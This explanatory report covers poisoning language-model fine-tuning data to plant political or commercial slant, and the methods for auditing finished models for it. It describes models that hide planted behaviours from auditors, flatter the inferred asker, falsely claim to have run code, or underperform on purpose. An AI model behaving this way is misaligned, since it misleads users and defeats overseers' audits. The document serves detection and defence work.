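Sun and colleagues think that training a model to predict instructions as well as responses dilutes the poison, because part of each adjustment to the weights then comes from instructions, which contain nothing planted. Defenders can do this without knowing anything about the attack, but the benefit varied widely between models. The attack planted particular words, and a slant that runs through a whole answer might be harder to dilute. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA may also help, though it did not stop Chaudhari and colleagues' narrative attacks. Making fewer passes through the data did little to weaken their advertising attack.

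Bhalla and colleagues tested methods for a developer who already suspects a particular trait. They altered 5% of the data in two stages of training to make Llama-3.1-8B more cheerful, formal, overconfident or averse to conflict. One method adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction can then account for the trait, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. This method and two others, which adjusted the model's internal activity or the training reward, substantially reduced the traits. Deleting individual tokens associated with a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread through the whole answer, as a slant usually is.

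### Official guidance

NIST's voluntary 2025 guidance on attacks against machine learning describes cleaning the training data and using more robust training methods as defences against poisoning. It also recommends that dataset publishers provide cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Someone who downloads the file can recalculate the code to detect any change since publication, but this does not reveal a slant that was already in the data when it was published.

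Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attacks. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not prescribe a particular test or set an acceptable poisoning rate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so a chatbot that summarises the news would usually fall outside Article 15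 even after those dates.

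## Measuring whether a model's answers are slanted

A developer who misses poisoned examples in the training data can still test the finished model for slant. This is easiest when an auditor already suspects a topic, because they can ask the model many questions about it and check whether the answers favor one side. But the auditor has to choose what to compare the answers with, and that choice can change the result.

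### What to compare the answers with

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to summarise local news. An auditor gives it 200 reports of public building projects that finished late but under budget, and 40% of its summaries lead with the delay. The table uses invented figures to show how four comparisons might turn out.

| Comparison | Share of summaries that lead with the delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
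| The base model | 20% | Fine-tuning made the model harsher |
| Models from other companies | 38% to 43% | The model is ordinary |
| Summaries by local journalists | 60% | The model is gentler than people are |
| The same reports with the ruling party's name swapped | 40% for either party | The model is even-handed |

All four verdicts can be true at once. Only the first shows that fine-tuning changed something, and the auditor would need to compare the model with one fine-tuned on clean data to tell whether the poison caused the change. Swapping the parties reveals favouritism towards one of them, but it misses a slant against council projects that applies whichever party runs the council.

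Comparing a model with its competitors misses any slant they all share. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for and against 14 political topics in 16 languages. A model judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The imbalance was worst for gender, immigration and climate change, and it ran in the same direction in all 11 models, so comparing any one of them with the other ten would have shown nothing unusual.

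Where a model falls on the political spectrum also depends on which country's politics it is compared with. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers collected about 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared their positions with those of the Swedish parties. Most of the models landed near the middle, and only Grok stood out clearly. American questionnaires usually place leading models on the left. The different tasks may explain some of this gap, but the same text can easily be centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

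Amayuelas and colleagues measured slant against each model's own writing instead of an outside standard. For every model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the passages in favour from those against. The classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1. This method could miss poisoning if fine-tuning moved all three kinds of passage in the same direction, because the neutral ones could keep the same position relative to the other two. An auditor could avoid this problem by placing the fine-tuned model's neutral passages on the base model's scale.

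About 88% of the variation in these scores came from differences in how requests were worded when the model, language and topic stayed the same. Of the remaining variation, the prompting language and its interaction with other factors accounted for 62%, and the choice of model for only 12%. An auditor therefore needs to test many wordings and use the same ones for both models. Testing only in English may also miss a slant that appears in Spanish.

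### Measuring frames and tone in summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi compared model-written summaries of BBC articles with human-written summaries. They labelled 15,499 model-written summaries by having three OpenAI models vote on whether each one was framed. An expert in framing analysis separately labelled 320 of these, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the expert labels and the vote was 0.616, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

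The expert labels also gave the researchers a way to correct the vote. Of the summaries that the models called framed, the experts agreed on 77.8%. Of those that the models called unframed, the experts considered 16.3% framed. For any group of summaries, this gives:

estimated framing rate = 0.778 · (share voted framed) + 0.163 · (share voted unframed)

By this measure, nearly all of the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political news more often than the human writers did. Many also did so for health and science news. Smaller models often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi think this is partly because these models' summaries were too poor to carry a clear frame.

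The corrected rate cannot fall below 16.3%, even for a model that never frames anything. The two percentages also depend on how common framing was among the 320 summaries, all written by models, so they may not apply to human writing. The main limitation for an auditor is that the labels don't record which side the framing favours. A model that frames half of its stories in favour of the government and half against it would get the same score as one that always favours the government.

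Standard tests of summaries don't capture even this much. In the two accounts of the library's reopening, both the £18,000 saving and the three-week delay pass a factuality test, which compares each claim with the source. A coherence test gives clear writing a high score, whatever its emphasis. A coverage test counts how many important facts a summary includes. A short summary has to leave most of them out, and the count doesn't show which side the missing facts would have helped. Overlap scores such as ROUGE are higher for a summary that leads with the delay if the human-written summary does too.

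Another option is to compare a summary with its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tone of every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, and most of these changes were to or from neutral.

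A high rate of change does not necessarily mean a slant, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The detailed results make it possible to separate the two:

| Model and material | Summary more positive than source | Summary more negative than source | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, news interviews | 14.2% | 10.6% | 3.6 points positive |
| Phi-3-mini, product reviews | 10.7% | 23.8% | 13.1 points negative |

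GPT-3.5 changed the tone of about a quarter of the interviews but leaned only slightly overall. Phi-3-mini often turned positive reviews into neutral summaries, a consistent lean that nobody planted. These models are small or old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Some of the changes may also be mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, since misjudging either the original or the summary can look like a change in tone.

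### Questionnaires and the person who seems to be asking

Many political audits give a model a multiple-choice questionnaire and place its answers on a left–right scale. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested whether the result depends on who is asking. The study used 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, a political quiz by Pew, and the Political Compass Test. In April 2026, the researchers collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

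With no description of the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence about the asker without changing the questions. For the 500 survey questions that most divided Americans by party, they recorded whether the model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

| Description of the asker | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
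|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

For the conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Describing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the share by no more than 5 points.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models respond by default as if a researcher were asking, and give the answers they predict a researcher wants. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, with no description of the asker, they picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time.

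Törnberg and Schimmel have strong evidence that answers depend on the asker's stated politics, but weaker evidence about where the default lean comes from. In a smaller test, describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American shifted the answers by at most 0.035 on their scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they were treating the asker as a researcher, describing the asker as a retiree should have made more of a difference. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one.

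Any audit built on a questionnaire therefore measures a model's response to a particular asker. Comparing a model with its base version does not fully solve this, because fine-tuning can change how much a model adapts to its users. Suppose a base model is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions by default and on 30% for a conservative asker, while the fine-tuned model is closer to them on 60% in both cases. The model would appear to have moved right by default and left for the conservative asker, but it may simply have stopped adapting. An auditor would have to repeat the questionnaire with several kinds of asker to detect this. Even then, multiple-choice answers would reveal little about what the model emphasises when it writes a summary.

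Who is asking seems to affect the answers much less in ordinary use. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 Americans who put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections. Each person asked twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, and the repeats showed how much answers vary by chance. Memory moved the answers towards the person's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. These results are preliminary and come from a different kind of test, so they can't be compared directly with the questionnaire figures.

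### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

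- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotional questions, especially liberal ones, drew more biased answers. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero, so a small score is hard to interpret.

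OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers answers on every subject, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mainly targets certain behaviours, such as talking as if the model had political opinions. A bigger problem for an auditor looking for planted slant is that OpenAI's test scores one answer at a time instead of comparing how the model treats each side.

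*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one request to defend the Democrats' approach to health care and one to defend the Republicans'. The main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both sides get similarly detailed and well-supported help. Of the two other scores, one counts refusals and the other counts answers that acknowledge opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

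The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Some models ran with their usual system prompts and others without, which may have affected the ranking. The test also used only single requests, mostly about US politics.

Later Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that the company announced 99% for its 5.5 models in October. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish one model from another.

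A model can score well on Anthropic's test and still frame its answers in a slanted way. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test built from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model judge compares the tested model's answers about each pair using a list of 38 techniques, including selective omission and uneven caveats, and rates the difference as none, slight or frequent. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but only 38% for consistent framing on the stricter one. It wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed particular states and extremist movements for the harms it mentioned.

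However, legitimate differences between the answers may explain some of the low score. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate accounts of them should differ, and a judge could mistake those differences for bias. Anthropic's test has the same weakness wherever the evidence for the two sides is unequal.

### How reliable are model judges?

Most of these tests use a language model to judge the answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree on 82% of them. Judges can also agree because they miss the same kinds of slant.

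Judges given the same instructions may also apply them differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do the task, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs to three judges, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured.

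Judges can disagree about how models rank, as well as about how slanted the answers are. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accounts of 500 contested historical events with a factual version and a revisionist one, meaning a version distorted for political purposes. With neutral requests, all three judges put the same models first and last, but their rankings differed when the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version. The table shows the share of answers that each judge did not consider closer to the factual version.

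| Model tested | GPT-5-nano as judge | Qwen3-235B as judge | Gemma-3-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% | 71.6% | 89.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 76.8% | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.1% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.3% |

Of these four models, the first two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the most resistant to revisionism, while Gemma rated them the least resistant. An auditor with only one judge would miss this disagreement. Using judges from several companies helps, as does having people check a sample of the answers.

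### Measuring change without a neutral standard

A more basic objection is that nobody can say what an unslanted answer would look like. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. If neutrality is the midpoint between two parties, it moves whenever one of them does. Equal treatment is not always right either. In their test, Ortu and colleagues count it as a fault when a model presents the factual and revisionist versions as equally valid.

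An auditor looking for poison can avoid much of this problem, because they only need to know whether the model has changed from a known base model. They can give both models the same questions and the same judge, and subtract one score from the other, as Graham and colleagues did. This also removes part of the judge's bias. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the slanted answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If s is the true share of slanted answers, then:

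measured share = f + (t − f) · s

measured change = (t − f) · (true change in s)

The false alarms cancel out in the second line. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, a real rise from 10% to 60% appears as a rise from 26% to 56%. With a stricter judge, whose t is 0.6 and f is 0.1, the same rise appears as 15% to 40%. The two judges give different rates for each model, but both show a large increase.

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models' answers. Chaudhari and colleagues' poisoned model wrote much longer answers than the clean one, and a judge might flag longer answers more often. If fine-tuning raised f from 0.2 to 0.3 in this way, the first judge would report a rise of 9 points even though the true share stayed at 10%. Having people label samples from both models would reveal such a difference.

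The auditor also has to distinguish change from chance variation, for example by running the base model twice and comparing the answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat different countries in international conflicts, uses control pairs for a similar purpose. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest gaps between the real pairs and the controls. Much of this came from their rejecting a scenario's premise for one country but not the other. They did this in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. An auditor should therefore count refusals separately from slanted answers.

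Phan and colleagues measured a change of this kind when they trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing sides alike. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, as graded by a different judge from the one used in training. Even a critic who rejects their idea of balance could accept that training substantially changed the answers.

A difference in slant between the base model and the fine-tuned model does not show which is fairer, because fine-tuning might have corrected an existing slant. The comparison also requires a base model that the auditor can query and trust. If someone had already poisoned the base model, both models could have the same slant, and the measured difference would then be close to zero.

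## Searching a finished model for an unknown slant

An auditor who already suspects a topic can test it with a few hundred questions. An auditor with no suspicion has to find the topic first, and the ability tests that developers run on every new model don't help with that. Sun and colleagues gave standard tests to the poisoned PoisonForge models, and every score was within 3.4 percentage points of the original model's.

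The size of the change was also a poor indicator of the attack's strength. The most successful single attack reached 91.5% on Qwen-3-8B, whose scores changed by an average of 0.8 points. The attacks were least effective on Mistral-7B, yet its scores changed most, by 2.0 points. The tests include no requests for poems, so they don't trigger the planted behaviour. The small changes may come from the clean examples, since the original models had not been trained on those either.

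### The cost of testing every topic

The auditor could instead list many topics and compare the model with its base model on each. Suppose the base model's answers on some topic lean one way 50% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's do so 60% of the time. The number of answers needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.6 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many answers.

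Each topic therefore needs 770 answers, and 500 topics need 385,000. Even then, about 25 topics with no slant would look slanted, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the total to about 1.1 million answers.

Retesting only the topics that look slanted requires fewer answers. If one topic out of 500 has a real slant, the first round would flag about 26 topics, and retesting those would take another 20,000 new answers. Only one or two false alarms would remain. But the real slant would have to be flagged in both rounds, which lowers the chance of catching it from 80% to 64%.

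Mistakes by a model judge also increase the number of answers needed. If the judge correctly flags 80% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points, and each model has to give about 1,080 answers per topic.

An auditor needs far fewer answers to find a strong habit. If ten answers from each model are enough, as they probably would be for the poems with American settings, an auditor could check 500 kinds of request with 10,000 answers. The auditor can check the same answers for many features, but checking 20 features on each kind of request takes 10,000 tests, which would produce about 500 false alarms at the 5% level.

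### Comparing answers without a list of topics

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that does not need the list. They gave two models the same 1,000 requests from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. The language model then turned each group into a hypothesis, for example that one model uses more tables. A model judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new requests.

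The method worked on a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. It detected that the model gave harmful advice, even though this showed in only 3.4% of the new pairs. It also detected that the model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original model's 496.

The method failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. It found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers reviewed the answers and found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in them, and that few of the requests gave a reason to mention it.

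A slant on a political topic could go undetected in the same way. A sample of 1,000 conversations from the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built would contain about three on immigration and probably none on abortion.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. Petri, a widely used one, came out in October 2025. Anthropic developed it and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor reads a short description of a situation, called a seed, and invents a user to fit it. It then talks to the target for up to 30 turns, and can go back and try another approach. The judge scores the conversation.

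Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes seed situations such as several models colluding, or a professional duty that conflicts with ethics. The scores cover behaviour such as deceiving users, helping with misuse and taking drastic action that nobody requested. A model that always leads with the delay in its library summaries would probably do well on all of these. Users can write their own seeds and scores, but they need some idea of what to look for.

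Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured in *AuditBench* how often an agent finds a hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it rarely admits to. Most of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, are not slants, but two come close: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of specific laws. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

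With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read conversations from Petri's default seeds, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Petri did help it spot models that agree with mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions of their own, and often used them to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They missed other behaviours that the chat-only agent usually found.

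The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool was less useful for models trained on example conversations, which are more like poisoned instruction–answer pairs. In the hardest group of those models, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, even though half of their training conversations displayed the behaviour. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the examples that planted an advertisement made up only 0.25% of the training data.

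Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits rarely detected a planted political loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it favoured. Detection was more common when the auditor did know, but still infrequent.

### Distill to Detect

A planted preference can change a model's probabilities without changing its words. When a model that favours owls writes about tax, the probability of "owl" as the next word might rise from one in a million to three in a million, and no reader would notice. Talaei and colleagues' method, Distill to Detect, looks for such changes and amplifies them. It trains a small adapter to make the base model imitate the suspect model. The adapter is too small to copy every difference, so it keeps the strongest consistent one. An auditing agent then questions the base model with the adapter attached.

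The adapter, which the researchers call a cartridge, is a block of trained numbers that acts like 16 extra tokens in front of the user's message. The base model's own weights stay fixed. The training uses 5,000 everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the bias, and minimises:

loss = average over requests x of Σ_y P_suspect(y | x) · log [P_suspect(y | x) / P_adapted(y | x)]

Here y runs over the possible next tokens, and P_adapted is the probability from the base model with the adapter. The loss is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

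The researchers' theorem explains why a small adapter might exaggerate a bias. It concerns the shift between the two models, which is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities for each token. The theorem treats this shift as the sum of two parts. The bias pushes the same few tokens up across many requests. The remainder is a scatter of other changes, and on unrelated requests it partly cancels the bias, which is why the model seems normal there. The best small adapter keeps the strongest recurring patterns, so it keeps the bias and loses some of the remainder. The amplification is then:

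amplification = 1 − (dropped part of the remainder) / (original total shift)

Both quantities are averages over unrelated requests, computed only on the tokens that express the bias. Suppose the bias raises the score for "owl" by 3 and the remainder lowers it by 2, for a total shift of 1. An adapter that keeps the whole bias but only half of the remainder gives a shift of 3 − 1 = 2. The dropped half contributed −1, so the amplification is 1 − (−1)/1 = 2.

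An adapter large enough to copy everything would give an amplification of 1, and one that is too small would lose part of the bias as well. A medium size should therefore work best. Talaei and colleagues tried sizes from 4 to 64 tokens, and the effect peaked at 16.

The theorem assumes that the bias is among the strongest patterns in the shift. The owl model supports this assumption, because the eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total shift. This result does not show amplification, which would need a figure above 100%. The evidence for amplification comes from the audits.

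For the main tests, the researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B to prefer owls and another to prefer the soft drink Fanta. They used subliminal learning, so the training text never mentioned either. Both models tended to name their favourite when asked about animals or drinks, but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise. The table shows the share of 30 audits that identified the preference, and includes imitation with LoRA and with a full copy of the model for comparison.

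| Preference and auditing agent | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Owls, AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta, AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |

The rise from 13% to 30% amounts to only five audits and could be due to chance, but the other three improvements with the cartridge are too large for that. The LoRA and full-copy versions had learned the preference too, naming Fanta in 70% and 74% of their answers to questions about favourite drinks. Talaei and colleagues think these larger versions also learned not to reveal it elsewhere.

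After the owl model was trained further on mathematics, Petri with the cartridge still found the preference in 28 of 30 audits. On another small model, Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised Petri's detection rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

### How far the method might reach

Petri had considerable help in these tests. Its default seeds target harmful behaviour, so Talaei and colleagues wrote new ones, which stated that the model had a hidden preference and suggested short questions about favourite foods, animals, brands and so on. The new seeds did not name the topic, but they did specify the kind of bias to look for. Questions about favourites would not reveal that a model sets poems in Texas or leaves delays out of its summaries.

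False findings are another problem. In about a quarter of the sessions, the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. The researchers therefore recommend looking at how often separate audits reach the same conclusion, instead of trusting any single one. But a false finding that turns up in 25% of audits is hard to tell from a true one that turns up in 30%. The researchers also report no test on a model without a planted bias, so it is unclear how often the cartridge would raise a false alarm by exaggerating a harmless effect of fine-tuning.

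The way Talaei and colleagues planted the preferences may have favoured the cartridge. Each preference came from an instruction placed in front of a teacher model's input. A cartridge also acts like text in front of the input, so a long enough one could reproduce the instruction's effect. A slant learned from poisoned examples does not come from such an instruction. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that data poisoning may spread a bias across many weaker patterns, which would make their method less effective.

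Most of a poisoned training set is clean. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples and 25 are poisoned, the strongest consistent difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model could be the usual length or format of the clean answers. The mathematics test suggests that a bias can survive a good deal of other training, but the bias in that test was strong to begin with.

The auditor also needs the base model and the suspect model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide to outsiders. The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and preferences that a single word can express. The researchers have not yet tested political framing, which they describe as a harder kind of bias.

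### Comparing internal activity with the base model

Someone who has both models' weights can also compare what happens inside them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and calculated, for each of the first five token positions:

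difference = average over texts of (activity in the fine-tuned model − activity in the original)

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference shows a change that affects the fine-tuned model on every subject. The researchers interpreted the difference in two ways. One method finds the words that correspond most closely to it. The other adds it to the model's activity while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary". Under the second, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

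An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to work out what each model had been trained on. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject or aim for 91% of them. An agent without the clues identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The rates for identifying the training content in more detail were 30% with the clues and 1% without them.

These traces fade quickly when the training data is less uniform. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into sets of 40,000 documents about false facts. A tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and with an equal amount the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. A set with 25 poisoned examples among 10,000 has 399 clean examples for each poisoned one. The method might show that a company had fine-tuned its model on reviews and poems, but it would probably not reveal where 25 of the poems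 were set.

The models in these tests had learned to state false facts, give bad advice, express a love of cats or play a word game. One set of false facts concerned abortion in Kansas, but it misstated the law instead of framing the issue in a slanted way.

Work on differences between separate models has come closer to framing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, made by the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A crosscoder breaks down the activity of both models into one list of features. Their version reserves some of the features for each model:

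activity in Llama ≈ Llama's own features + shared features

activity in Qwen ≈ Qwen's own features + shared features

Among Qwen's own features, the program found several for narratives that favour China, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, although it was not set up to look for politics. Among Llama's, it found one for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is unique or superior. Adjusting the Communist Party feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off, and strengthening the American exceptionalism feature made Llama generate statements that the United States was superior.

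These leans came from each company's whole training process, so they may be much larger than any that a few poisoned examples would leave. In a test with artificial data, reserving features for each model also found more of the real differences, but usually with more false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes fine-tuning makes to a single model.

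AuditBench offers some evidence on a planted political lean, though its internal tools did not compare the suspect model with its base. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, an agent that could only chat with the model found the lean in 1 of 16 runs. The agent found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 15 with a tool that only varied the prompts. None of these teams tested whether comparing a model with its base reveals a framing planted through fine-tuning.

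### Making a model describe or reveal its habits

Another approach makes the suspect model describe its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known habits. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its habit when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to any new model built on the same base. For some copies, the training data was mostly ordinary conversations with a few examples of a habit mixed in, similar to a poisoned dataset.

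In the AuditBench test, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the advantage may be very small.

The adapter can also make models report habits they don't have. With the adapter applied, 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform on tests described such behaviour, compared with 33.0% of answers from two models that do so on certain tests. The adapter was also worse at revealing behaviours that were already in the base model. Two such behaviours were described in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had added them later. A slant planted in the base model would therefore be harder to find.

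An auditor with a rough guess can test it by more fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction p of the trainable weights to change, and calculated:

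recovered share = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. One Qwen model sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. With 5% of the weights trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

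An auditor's guess about the slant does not have to be exact. For the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used examples that argued for rapid deployment of advanced AI and dismissed safety checks. The model learned these more readily than its base model did. The method separated all seven AuditBench models they tested from the base, though they had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. An auditor who suspected a news model of hostility to public spending could use the method without knowing that the slant appears only in stories about libraries.

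The result depends on how many weights can change. If too few can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them can, both learn the behaviour and the difference largely disappears. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

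## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all the experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data, the attackers were researchers. The real-world cases documented by December 2026 and described below took other routes, and none involves a political narrative covertly planted through fine-tuning data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey written for an Israeli security institute, features four prominent cases of data poisoning, but none of them fits that description either. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users quickly corrupted in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION; a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda; and a study of a model for the drug warfarin. Tay comes closest because users changed its behaviour by talking to it, but everyone could see the result.

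The lack of a known case says little about whether anyone has tried. Let h be the chance that at least one attack would have become public by now if such attacks were happening. Then:

P(attacks are happening | no known case) = prior · (1 − h) / [prior · (1 − h) + (1 − prior)]

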